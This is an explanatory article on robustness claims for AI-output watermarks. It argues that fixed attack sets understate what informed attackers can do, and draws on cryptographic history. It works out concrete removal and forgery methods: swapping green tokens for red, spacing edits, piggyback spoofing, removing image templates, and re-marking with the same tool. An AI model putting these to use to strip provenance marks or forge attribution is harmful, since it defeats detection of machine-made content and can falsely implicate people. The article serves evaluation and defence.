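# Watermark Robustness Claims: Fixed Attack Sets and Attackers Who Know the Scheme

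## What does a watermark do, and what does it mean to call it robust?

In generative AI, a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider puts into the text or images its model produces, so that the provider can recognise them later. Finding the pattern requires a *watermark key*, a secret value that determines which pattern the provider embeds, and a *detector*, a test that uses the key to check whether a text or image carries the watermark.

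A provider can also trace AI output by attaching a signed note to a file's metadata, but *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's image watermark, points out that metadata often disappears by accident and anyone can delete it on purpose. Classifiers that look for the style of machine writing need no help from the provider, but according to *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), they do badly on material unlike their training data and may wrongly flag writing by some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often than others. A watermark is part of the wording or the pixels, and for many schemes the provider can set in advance the *false-positive rate*, the share of unmarked content that the detector wrongly flags. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required AI providers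 to mark what their models generate. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives this requirement as Anthropic's reason for marking the text of its Claude models.

A watermark is of little use if the first edit removes it, so developers test their watermarks against edits such as cropping, compression and paraphrasing, and call the ones that survive *robust*. The meaning of *robust* depends on who does the editing and how much they know about the watermark.

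### A text watermark, step by step

Language models write one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary (often 50,000 or more) a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that changes the scores just before the draw. In its keyed form it runs like this for every new token:

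1. A hash function takes the watermark key and the token just written. It returns a number that looks random but comes out the same whenever the inputs are the same.
2. That number seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a *green list*, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a *red list*, which holds the rest.
3. The system adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted scores, and the cycle starts again with a fresh split.

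The nudge in step 3 has the most effect when the model finds several words about equally likely. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the model rated a green word and a red word equally likely, the green one now comes up 88% of the time. But if the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99% after "Barack", a red "Obama" still comes out about 93% of the time, even if every rival is green. So the scheme does little harm to the text where only one word will do, but it also adds little evidence of the watermark there.

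The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists lands on green a fraction γ of the time by luck, and the watermarked model does so more often. For a text of T tokens, g of them green, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would give.

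A text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 would have about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If 140 tokens are green, z = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7. A provider who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% sets the threshold at z = 2.33, or 117 green tokens, so the detector flags this text. A 1% rate would still mean about 100 false accusations for every 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of z = 4, or 129 green tokens out of 200, at which the detector would flag about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts by chance.

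Their measurements on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, agree with the arithmetic for unedited text. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them at z = 4 without flagging any of the human-written comparison texts. With δ = 1, it caught only 76.7%. Most of the passages it missed at δ = 2 were ones where the model had little choice of words, such as when it recited memorised text almost word for word.

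The paper first presents the scheme without a key. The hash function alone then determines the lists, so anyone can run the detector, and anyone can also look up which words to swap to escape it. Once a key is added, an attacker who has read the whole algorithm still cannot tell green from red without collecting a lot of marked text and counting which words follow which. The provider can make the counting harder by feeding several preceding tokens into the hash instead of one, but then a single changed word scrambles the lists at every later position that depends on it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a window of two or three tokens for the simple version of the scheme.

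### Marks in the random draw, marks in images

A green list raises the probability of some words, whereas another family of text watermarks keeps the model's probabilities and replaces only the source of randomness used to sample from them. The best-known example is SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. A hash of the key and the last four tokens produces a seed, which fixes a series of scoring functions that each give every token a 0 or a 1. In the paper's three-layer illustration, the system draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them in a knockout tournament. The first function decides the four opening matches, the second the semi-finals and the third the final, with ties broken at random, and the winner becomes the next token. (The experiments generally used 30 layers.) Averaged over all seeds, each token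 keeps its original probability because the functions favour no token in advance. A detector recomputes the scores and averages them over the text, which gives about 0.5 for unmarked text and a higher value for marked text. Anthropic, whose own watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, compares the method to a board game in which the players use digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The players wouldn't notice, but someone with the record of moves could check it against pi. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a related scheme, Gumbel-max sampling, which gives each candidate token a keyed pseudo-random number R between 0 and 1 and picks the one with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. This also preserves each token's probability on average.

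Many image watermarking schemes add the mark to a finished picture. A trained neural network, the encoder, adds a faint pattern, and a companion network, the decoder, detects it. SynthID-Image works this way, so Google can apply it to the output of any image generator. Other schemes add the mark before the picture exists. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues choose that starting noise so that its Fourier transform, its breakdown into coarse and fine waves, contains a set of concentric rings that serve as the key. To test a picture, the model's owner runs the generation steps backwards to estimate the starting noise, then measures how far that estimate lies from the rings. Rotating the picture leaves the mark largely in place because a circle looks the same after a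 rotation. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes a family of such designs. In all of them, the mark is only as robust as the backward run is accurate, a limit that *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark for image watermarks, describes for Tree-Ring.

### Removal, forgery and the quality constraint

An attacker can defeat a watermark in two ways. *Removal*, also called scrubbing, erasure or evasion, means changing marked content so that the detector no longer flags it while the content stays useful. *Forgery*, or spoofing, means making the detector flag content that the provider's model never produced. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) considers forgery the more damaging, because it turns the watermark into false evidence against a provider or a person. It also describes piggyback spoofing, a kind of forgery that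 requires no knowledge of the key. The attacker inserts a false or harmful sentence into a genuine marked text. A robust mark survives the edit, so the detector attributes the inserted words to the model. Resistance to editing therefore makes removal harder but helps this kind of forgery, which is one reason to ask which attacks a robust watermark resists.

An attacker can always remove a watermark by deleting the text or painting the image black, but the result is useless to a student who needs an essay or a propagandist who needs a picture. A test of robustness therefore needs a *quality constraint*, a stated level of meaning or visual quality that the attacked content must keep for the attack to count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, for example, considered only attacks whose output stays close in quality to what the unmarked model would have written.

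Requiring attacks to preserve text quality can change which one ranks first. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked removal attacks on text watermarks by how often the detector stopped flagging the text, and by how often it stopped flagging a text that also passed an automatic quality check. On a corpus of web text, the best attack by the first measure was SIRA, which rewrites only the spans that a stand-in model identifies as suspicious. When quality counted, asking a language model to rewrite the whole passage ranked first at all three levels of strictness tested. A developer who tested only against SIRA would have missed the attack that works best in practice.

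The provider must also preserve quality. Gowal and colleagues note that robust marking is trivial if the mark can be visible, since one could stamp a large logo across every picture. A robustness figure is meaningful only if both the marked original and the attacked copy must be good enough to use.

How robust a watermark needs to be is open to argument. Anthropic expects its watermark to partly survive light editing and concedes that a rewrite replacing every word will remove it, adding that such a text is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is a fair point about a poem. But a fake news story affects readers through what it tells them, whatever the wording, so if an attack only has to preserve meaning, the full rewrite counts as a successful removal.

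### Who is the attacker?

A *threat model* describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, the attacker is a forger who generates an image through the owner's service and then tries to escape detection with common image manipulations. The robustness that Wen and colleagues report applies to this attacker. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume an attacker with access to the watermarked model and some much weaker public models, reasoning that anyone with an equally strong unmarked model would simply use that. They leave out people who patiently rewrite the text by hand.

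Gowal and colleagues distinguish robustness, meaning survival of everyday changes such as compression or resizing, from security, which concerns people who set out to remove, forge or steal the mark. Much of the literature uses "robust" for both. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), the same crop may be ordinary handling or an attack, depending on why someone chose it and what they knew about the detector. The paper argues that a score mixing the two describes neither how a watermark performs in deployment nor how secure it is.

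Most published tests use a *fixed attack set*, a list of attacks that the testers choose in advance and apply unchanged to every scheme under test. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark for image watermarks, uses such a list, ranging from simple distortions to attacks that regenerate the picture. In *Made to Measure* (2026), whoever deploys the watermark lists the attacks it should withstand, along with a false-positive rate, a minimum image quality and a limit on delay. An *adaptive attack*, by contrast, is designed or tuned against the particular scheme under test. An *informed attacker*, who knows the whole method but not the key, is best placed to do this. Security engineers usually plan for this attacker, following a rule from cryptography called Kerckhoffs's principle.

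The worked example shows roughly how much such knowledge helps an attacker. Suppose the attacker wants to reduce the 140 green tokens to 116, just under the 1% threshold. Swapping one token without the key redraws the colour at that position and at the next one, whose list depends on it. A redraw lowers the chance of green from 70% to 50%, so the attacker has to redraw 120 positions on average. Rewriting one continuous stretch takes 119 changed tokens. Changing words at random places, a common attack in fixed sets, takes about 74. An attacker who has read how the lists depend on the previous token will leave at least one word untouched between changes, so that no position is redrawn twice, and needs only 60. An attacker who had stolen the key would need only about a dozen, by choosing red replacements that also turn the next word red, though Kirchenbauer and colleagues expect such forced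 choices to hurt the text.

In this simple case, an attacker who knows the method needs about a fifth less work than one making random swaps. The saving could be larger for other schemes, or for attackers who do something cleverer than spacing out their edits. This raises two questions about any claim that a watermark is robust. What does surviving a fixed attack set prove about an attacker who knows the scheme? And how should a developer test the claim before publishing it?

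## What does passing a fixed set of attacks prove?

Passing a fixed set of attacks proves that those attacks, at those settings, rarely work on samples like the ones tested. But a robustness claim covers every attack the threat model allows, including ones the testers never thought of.

### The best attack on the list and the best attack there is

Some notation makes the gap precise. Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, with every setting and every combination counted as a separate attack. For an attack a and a marked sample x, let s(a, x) be 1 if the detector no longer flags the attacked copy and the copy still meets the quality constraint, and 0 otherwise. The success rate R(a) is the average of s(a, x) over all samples. An attacker will use the best attack available, so a robustness claim has to put a limit on

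S(A) = the maximum of R(a) over all a in A

Testers run a list L of attacks and measure S(L), the highest success rate of any attack on the list. L is only part of A, the set of attacks available to an attacker, so S(L) cannot exceed S(A), the attacker's true success rate. If the best attack in L removes the watermark from 2% of texts, the best attack in A removes it from at least 2%. Developers often present this lower bound as an upper bound.

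*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about image classifiers, which attackers can fool with very small changes to a picture. It treats the attacks used in a test as a stand-in for the true worst case, and in that field the stand-in has often misled people. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers soon showed most papers proposing a defence to be wrong, largely because security is so hard to evaluate.

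Testers can also understate the danger of the attacks they did run by reporting only how often each one succeeds on its own. Suppose paraphrasing removes the mark from 40 of 100 texts, and translating into French and back removes it from 35, including 20 on which paraphrasing failed. The best single attack succeeds on 40% of the texts, but an attacker who tries both and keeps whichever works succeeds on 60%. Counting the strongest attack for each text never gives a lower rate than the best single attack, and it gives a higher one whenever another attack succeeds where that one fails. To reach 60%, the attacker has to know which version escaped detection, for instance by submitting both to the real detector. Without that access, 60% is the most an attacker could achieve by choosing one of the two for each text. Tests of image classifiers often count the strongest attack for each image, as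 AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, does.

A small test also leaves uncertainty about the attacks it includes. If an attack's true success rate is p, then n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after zero successes in n trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 3% for 100 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. If none of 34 attacks succeeds on any of 1,000 pictures, the 0.3% limit also holds for an attacker who picks the best of the 34 for each picture. Testing more pictures doesn't limit the success rate of an attack outside the 34.

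### 118 changes or 24

The 200-token text with 140 green tokens shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the provider now uses one fixed green list, containing half the vocabulary, at every position. A provider might prefer this design because replacing a word no longer changes the list for the next word.

An attacker who doesn't know the list can replace words at random. As before, each change removes 0.2 green tokens on average. The 1% threshold is about 116.5 green tokens, so the average count falls below it after about 118 changes (23.5 / 0.2). The earlier example gave 120 because it counted down to a whole 116 tokens. If a developer tested this attack on many such texts, the detector would still flag about 99% of them with 30% of the words replaced and about 72% with half replaced. The developer could fairly write that the watermark usually survives when half the words are replaced.

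An attacker who has learned the green list, by counting which words the model overuses, replaces a green word with a red one every time. Each swap lowers the green count by one, so 24 swaps bring it from 140 to 116 and the detector stops flagging the text. This attacker changes 12% of the words, compared with 59% for one who doesn't know the list, and can choose the green words that are easiest to replace without hurting the text.

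The choice of attack even changes which design looks better:

| Design | Changes needed at random places | Changes needed by an attacker who exploits the design |
|---|---|---|
| List depends on the previous token | about 74 | 60, by spacing out the edits |
| One fixed list | about 118 | 24, by swapping green for red |

A developer who compared the two designs on random edits would choose the fixed list. An attacker could learn the changing lists too, and would then need only about a dozen changes. But learning them would take far more marked text, because each preceding token has its own list.

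If a quality constraint allows at most 50 changed words, random replacement succeeds on roughly one text in 700. A developer who tries it on 100 texts will most likely see no successes, and the 3/n rule will then put the success rate below 3%. That bound is correct for random replacement, but the attacker with the list succeeds on every text that contains 24 green words with acceptable red substitutes.

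Adding more attacks of the same kind would not fix the test. Any attack that chooses replacements without information about the green list will pick a green word about half the time. Even if it somehow replaced only green words, it would remove an average of just 0.5 green tokens per change and need about 47 changes, about twice as many as an attacker who learned the list.

### From StirMark to WARP

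Fixed attack sets have long been used in image watermarking. In November 1997 Markus Kuhn released StirMark, a program that imitates printing and rescanning a picture by stretching, shearing, shifting or rotating it by a small random amount. With the default settings, the corners move inwards by no more than 2% of the width or height, and a single pass causes almost no visible loss. The program came from the observation that most marking software survived one simple manipulation, such as a rotation or a round of compression, but failed under combinations of them or under small random distortions. *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1998) presented the research behind it.

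StirMark did not target any particular scheme. In *StirMark*, the program's web page, Kuhn (1997) proposed it as a minimum requirement and called any mark that failed it "unacceptably easy to break". Every marking tool that he and his colleagues could find failed it more or less reliably, especially when medium-quality JPEG compression followed. Kuhn also advised users to turn up the distortion if the default settings did not remove the mark, so even the earliest version allowed some tuning.

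In the 1990s many papers claimed a "robust" watermark, but each used its own criteria. *A fair benchmark for image watermarking systems* (Kutter and Petitcolas, 1999) proposed a single procedure to make the claims comparable. The tester embeds an 80-bit mark as strongly as possible while keeping the picture's quality at 4 or better on a 5-point scale, runs StirMark to produce a set of distorted copies, and tries to read the mark from each copy. Each success earns a point. The tester averages the points for each type of attack, scales these averages to 20, and averages them to get a final score between 0 and 20. Part of the purpose was to let outsiders test commercial software without knowing how it worked.

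An average score is a poor guide to an attacker's chances. A scheme that survives nine of ten types of attack and always fails the tenth scores 18 out of 20, but anyone who wants to remove the mark will use the tenth. The procedure weighted every type equally and did not distinguish deliberate attacks from ordinary handling. A single number was convenient for buyers comparing products, but it did not show which attacks succeeded, which is what an attacker would want to know.

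According to the information hiding homepage's *Stirmark Benchmark 4.0*, later versions of StirMark had longer lists of tests, and its developers planned an automated public service to run them. By 2001 the StirMark tests were standard and the best schemes did well on them. Many survived rotation and scaling by embedding a *template*, a regular pattern that lets the detector work out how the picture was turned or resized and undo the change.

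Designers added the template to pass tests like StirMark's, but an attacker who knows about it can remove it. Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and Pun (1999) described the method in *Watermark attacks*, a set of workshop slides from the University of Geneva. The attacker cuts the picture into blocks and averages their Fourier transforms, which blurs out the picture's own content and leaves the template as sharp peaks. The attacker then deletes those peaks from the whole picture and rotates it slightly, and the detector can no longer correct for the rotation.

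Two years later, Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues (2001), in *Attack modelling*, built a second benchmark from attacks of this sort, which use knowledge of the image, the watermark and the algorithm. One attack estimates the mark by smoothing the picture, then adds a pattern of opposite sign in the textured areas where people are least likely to notice it. The benchmark had six categories, each worth one point. Two commercial programs scored 0.79 and 1.75, and a third scheme scored 3.52. All three failed completely against template removal, and also against smoothing followed by StirMark's random bending. Those failures don't depend on how the testers averaged the other results. The evidence is thin, though, because the test covered only three schemes and five pictures, and one of the researchers had designed the highest-scoring scheme. One category also measured forgery instead of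 removal.

Early test designers knew their tests were limited. Kutter and Petitcolas called their list of attacks a minimum. Petitcolas (2001), in *Digital watermarking and cryptography*, advised designers to plan for an informed attacker. The Geneva slides included the same advice and listed attacks "based on knowledge of method" as a separate family that StirMark did not cover.

*WARP*, a benchmark in the proceedings of the November 2026 ACM Multimedia conference, covers 32 watermarking schemes. Of these, 26 add the mark to a finished picture and six build it into the generation process. The researchers attacked 2,000 pictures per scheme in 34 ways, including compression, noise, cropping, regeneration by another image model, filters that smooth out hidden patterns, and watermark-removal tools published by other researchers. In total they processed more than 2.8 million images. The earlier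 benchmark *WAVES* ran 20 attacks on only three schemes.

No scheme tested in *WARP* survived every attack. Many modern schemes tolerated moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops, but rotation by anything other than a right angle defeated many of them. Regeneration did the most damage, especially to marks added after generation. Marks built into the generation process resisted it much better, with Gaussian Shading and MaXsive doing best. StegaStamp was the most robust of the marks added afterwards, but it changed the picture more visibly. *WARP* concludes that a scheme's robustness depends on how well its design matches the threat and is not a general property of the scheme.

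One of their experiments comes close to testing an informed attacker. The researchers used each of the 26 tools that mark finished pictures to write a second mark over the first. Most marks survived fairly well when the second mark came from a different tool, although strong tools often erased weak marks. But using the same tool again effectively removed the original mark in most schemes. The exceptions were mainly schemes with a key, where the original mark could survive if the second mark used a different key. To remove the mark in many of the other schemes, an attacker needs only to know which tool the provider used and have a copy of it.

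*WARP* still compares schemes overall by averaging the detection rate over all attacks, as the 1999 benchmark did, so the result depends on which attacks are in the list. Adding ten more mild distortions would raise the average of every scheme that tolerates them without making any scheme safer. The breakdown by attack, which *WARP* also provides, is more useful to someone who expects an attacker. The list also fixes the strength of each attack. JPEG compression ranks as a weak attack at moderate settings, but at low quality settings it is competitive with much more elaborate methods.

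### Designing for the test

Once a list of attacks is public, designers can prepare for it. Since 2018, most neural watermarks for finished pictures have had a layer that damages the picture between the encoder and the decoder. Training adjusts the system until the decoder can read the mark despite the damage. This works well for the kinds of damage the designers included in that layer.

*ONRW* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides a mark in the noise from which a diffusion model rebuilds a picture. While embedding the mark, the method applies simulated cropping, rotation, resizing, brightness changes and JPEG compression at random, and adjusts the noise until an existing decoder can still recover the message. The paper reports beating Stable Signature, a well-known scheme, by an average of 10% across 12 image transformations. Resizing, brightness changes, cropping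 and JPEG compression appear in both the embedding procedure and the evaluation, so the scores on those four mostly show that the mark survives changes it was prepared for. The results on noise, filters and rebuilding the picture with another neural network are better evidence of robustness, because the embedding procedure did not simulate those attacks.

Training against likely damage is legitimate, and a designer who left out JPEG compression would be careless. But if testers use the same list of attacks as the designers, the score no longer predicts how the mark will respond to anything else. Uesato and colleagues describe this risk for image classifiers. A model can become better at resisting the attacks used to measure it without getting closer to true worst-case robustness, which they call "obscurity to an adversary". They adapted attacks that work without access to a model's internal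 gradients and used them to reduce the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to almost zero.

Testers can reduce the overlap by withholding some attacks from the designers. This gives a better idea of how well the mark survives unfamiliar damage, but the withheld attacks were still chosen without looking at the scheme. In the example with the fixed green list, a secret set of random edits would produce the same reassuring result as a published one.

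### What fixed sets are good for

Much of what happens to a picture or a text is not an attempt to remove its watermark. Photo-sharing sites compress every upload, for example, and people crop their holiday photos. For accidental damage like this, the average loss rate is the right figure, because the provider wants to know how many marks will be lost in ordinary use. If testers copy a site's compression settings and all 10,000 of their marked pictures keep the mark, the 3/n rule puts the loss rate on similar uploads below 0.03%. That limit holds until the site changes its settings, and then the testers can run the same set again.

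Fixed sets also make fair comparison possible, which was the reason for Kutter and Petitcolas's benchmark. If two developers each invent their own attacks, a difference between their scores may come from the attacks instead of the watermarks. In *WARP*, every scheme faced the same attacks, and the ranking stayed largely the same across five image collections with different resolutions. A provider choosing a watermark to survive ordinary processing can rely on that ranking more than on the developers' own figures. A developer who changes the encoder can also rerun the same attacks to see whether the new version has lost its resistance to cropping.

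A fixed set can also refute a robustness claim, since one successful attack within the threat model disproves it. Kuhn's program did this to the marking tools of 1997 without using any information about how they worked. But an attack counts only if the attacked copy is still good enough. The quality requirement in the 1999 benchmark applied to the marked picture before the attack, and Voloshynovskiy and colleagues objected that the attack tools of the time often left pictures too damaged to sell. Rotation is harder to dismiss on these grounds. It is among the most destructive attacks in *WARP*, and Kutter and Petitcolas had already pointed out that tilting a picture slightly does not usually reduce its commercial value. If a mark disappears when someone straightens a photo, it has failed under ordinary editing.

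## Why assume that the attacker knows the method?

With the fixed green list, an attacker who knew the design and had learned the list escaped detection by changing 24 words instead of 118. A developer might still trust a watermark because nobody outside the company knows its design. Armies long trusted their ciphers for the same reason, and the rule that engineers follow today, to assume that the attacker knows the method, began as an argument against that practice.

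### A rule from 1883

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher can rely on ingenious tricks if a few people use it to exchange letters for a while, but that it has to meet six requirements if commanders will use it indefinitely. The second, now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that people must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like.

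By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines, not of the key. He was worried about capture in battle, not disloyal clerks. If many people carried the secret equipment, the enemy might capture it in any battle where one of them fought, so only commanders-in-chief could safely have it. He condemned the French army's code book for this reason alone. He also rejected an Austrian colonel's improved cipher grille, a plate with holes that the writer turns while filling in letters, because it depended on secrecy, though he thought it seemed undecipherable. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

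Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* made the rule part of a mathematical theory in 1949. It defines a cipher as a set of transformations, one for each key, and assumes that the enemy knows the set and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because designers must expect the enemy to find out how the system works eventually. The short version, "the enemy knows the system", is called *Shannon's maxim*. Under his definition, a system with only one key gives no secrecy, since the enemy has the same information as the intended reader, and a watermark without a key has the same weakness.

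### How secret designs get out

Too many people may know the method for it to stay secret. In 1996 the film studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts films on DVDs to prevent copying. Player manufacturers needed the technology to decrypt the discs, and hundreds received it under licences with strict security terms, according to the court's findings in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a lawsuit over software that broke CSS. DVDs went on sale in early 1997, and in late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed player and found the algorithm and keys. They wrote a program called DeCSS that decrypted the films, and within months hundreds of websites claimed to offer it.

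Within weeks of the algorithm becoming public, someone showed how weak it was. CSS had a 40-bit key, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, Stevenson (1999) showed how to recover a disc's key in about 2²⁵ (34 million) steps, which took less than 18 seconds on a 450 MHz home computer. Each disc holds its own key encrypted under some 400 player keys, so if a player key leaked, the studios could have left the copy encrypted under it off new discs. That would not have stopped Stevenson's attack, which needed no player key.

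Attackers can also work out a design from a product they have bought, without a leak. NXP kept the cipher secret in its MIFARE Classic, a contactless card for public transport and office doors. About 200 million of the cards were in use in 2008. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008) describes how researchers reconstructed the cipher by analysing images of the chip's circuits and the messages it exchanged, although many people had thought that recovering a design from hardware was too expensive.

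In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) studied the radio messages between cards and readers to work out the card's cipher. They built a device for about €40 that could pose as a card. The cipher has a 48-bit internal state and computes each output bit from some of those 48 bits. By choosing the card's messages and the key of their own reader, the researchers could set the state to any value. They changed one bit of the state and checked whether the first encrypted bit from the reader changed too. If it did, the cipher was using that bit to compute its output. By repeating this for many states, they identified the 20 bits that affect the output. To work out how the cipher combined them, they started from a similar NXP cipher already described online.

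Once researchers knew the cipher used in London's Oyster card and the Dutch transport card, they could recover a secret key in less than a second from one or two attempts by a reader to authenticate a card. They carried out their attacks on both cards. People can also study a watermark by asking a provider's model for marked text, and researchers have already tried to identify deployed watermarks this way.

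### Replacing a key and replacing a design

A system that depends on a secret design has to be replaced if the design leaks. The survey *Digital Watermarking Security* points out that when only the key has to stay secret, a leak harms only the data marked with that key.

GSM, the digital mobile phone standard, showed how hard it can be to replace a design. Phones encrypted calls with a cipher called A5/1, or with the weaker A5/2 where export rules barred A5/1. Outsiders could see the designs only if they needed to know them and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Barkan, Biham and Keller recount in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (2007) that a rough outline of A5/1 leaked first, and that the researcher Briceno recovered both ciphers from a phone in 1999. Other cryptographers broke A5/2 immediately afterwards. Barkan and his colleagues could find an A5/2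 key in less than a second from a few dozen milliseconds of encrypted conversation.

In 2002 the GSM standard gained a third cipher, A5/3, whose design was public. But GSM had over a billion customers, and phones that still supported A5/2 remained at risk even on networks that used A5/3. An attacker with a fake base station could make a phone switch to A5/2 and work out its key, which also worked on the real network because the phone used the same key with every cipher. Creating a fresh key for every call did not help, because the attacker could break each new key just as quickly. The MIFARE Classic was also hard to replace. Eight years after researchers had published its cipher, Meijer (2016), in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards Extended*, described it as still the most widely deployed contactless smartcard in the world.

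Replacing a key is easier than replacing the method, but it also has drawbacks. Kerckhoffs considered a changeable key essential, but warned commanders not to count on changing it during a long campaign. A watermark provider who changes keys must still recognise text marked with the old ones, so the detector has to try every key. With ten keys and a false-positive rate of 1% for each, it would wrongly flag about 10% of unmarked texts, unless the provider raised the threshold and accepted more missed watermarks.

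### Letting strangers attack the design first

Strangers can find faults in a published design before anyone depends on it. In 1997 the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a new encryption standard, and it published the proposals so that anyone could try to break them. One of the fifteen candidates it accepted in 1998 was Magenta, from Deutsche Telekom. Several cryptographers found weaknesses in Magenta as soon as its designers presented it at the first conference. No customer was using it, so its failure did almost no harm. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, a design by two Belgian cryptographers, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year. Ten years later, the best published attack on the version with 128-bit keys was only about four times faster than trying every key, whereas Stevenson's attack on CSS was about 33,000 times faster.

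Secrecy did not cause all the weaknesses in the broken ciphers. Stevenson notes that CSS had a 40-bit key to comply with US export rules, and the designers of A5/2 weakened it for export. But secrecy made it harder for customers to discover how little protection they had. The three cases show that secrecy can fail even when large industries try to maintain it, but not how often it fails, because a secret cipher that nobody recovers does not lead to a paper about its recovery.

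### What secrecy is worth

The blog Financial Cryptography (2004) objected that plenty of systems do provide "security through obscurity", meaning security that relies on a secret design. An attacker who doesn't know the method has to spend time finding it. CSS lasted about two and a half years before Johansen and his collaborators published DeCSS, and GSM's ciphers lasted most of a decade.

Shannon's theory gives a way to estimate how much protection a secret method adds, because an attacker who is unsure which cipher the sender used can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. Suppose a picture carries one of 32 known watermarks, all equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so the attacker has to try at most 32 tailored attacks instead of one. A 128-bit key adds 128 bits. A new design could take more work to break, since the attacker has no list to choose from, but once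 one person works it out and publishes it, everyone else can use the result. Someone who finds a key has broken only what that key protects.

Kerckhoffs faced a version of this objection from officers who thought a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, since orders in war soon go out of date. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, and that an enemy who had broken one message could immediately read every other message sent with the same key. The objection is stronger for watermarks in some cases. A method that stays secret for a month might be enough for a provider that only needs to trace a rumour during an election week, but not for one that promises to recognise its output years later.

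Intelligence agencies keep some of their own ciphers classified, but they can still follow the principle by designing those ciphers to be safe if the secret gets out. Steven Bellovin, an American security researcher, wrote in 2009 that a former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre had told him the standard assumption there was that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. This is second-hand, but it suggests that the agency treated secrecy as an extra layer of protection. Agencies can also control who handles their equipment much more tightly than a company that sells to the public can.

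Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to be secure even if its design becomes public, so developers should design and test it as if the attacker had read the documentation. The principle doesn't require publication, although Kerckhoffs wanted methods taught openly. Petitcolas argued in 2001 that watermarking schemes for wide use should be published, as commercial ciphers are. A provider that keeps its design secret can still follow the principle by giving testers the full design under a confidentiality agreement and asking them to break it.

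### Robustness and security

Petitcolas also applied the principle to hidden messages, and suggested that a hiding system is secure if an opponent who understands it but lacks the key can find no evidence of a message. *Watermarking security: theory and practice* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) gives a way to measure how well a watermarking scheme protects its key. It assumes that every marked item reveals a little about the key, and defines the scheme's *security level* as the number of items an attacker must observe to estimate the key.

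In this line of work, *robustness* means that the mark survives processing, and *security* means that people who know the method cannot learn the key. Google DeepMind's account of SynthID-Image uses *security* more broadly. The narrower definition is useful because a design can become more robust while becoming less secure, or the reverse.

The two green-list designs show this. In the worked example, 70% of the tokens are green instead of 50%. If the watermark favours all green words equally, a word that makes up one in every 1,000 tokens of ordinary text appears 1.4 times per 1,000 tokens of marked text if it is green and 0.6 times if it is red. Over 240 marked texts of 200 tokens each, it should appear about 67 times if green and 29 times if red, which is enough of a difference to identify its colour correctly about 99% of the time.

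If the list depends on the previous token, the attacker has to count pairs of words rather than single words. If the preceding word also makes up one in 1,000 tokens, reaching the same certainty takes 1,000 times as much text, or 240,000 passages. The fixed list survives random edits better but is much less secure. An attacker has to know the method to decide whether to count words or pairs.

Cayre and Bas (2008) later ranked schemes in four classes by how much someone who knows the method can learn from marked items. In the lowest class, they can learn the key. In the highest, marked items are statistically identical to unmarked ones, so a collection of them reveals nothing about the key or whether a watermark exists. This condition is close to Petitcolas's definition of a secure hiding system.

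### Where the comparison with ciphers fails

A watermark can't make content useless to anyone without the key, as a good cipher does, because customers have to read the text or look at the picture. Shannon's theory left out systems that hide a message inside something innocent, which he called mainly a psychological problem. Petitcolas noted that someone attacking a watermark usually knows it is there and only has to change the content until the detector fails.

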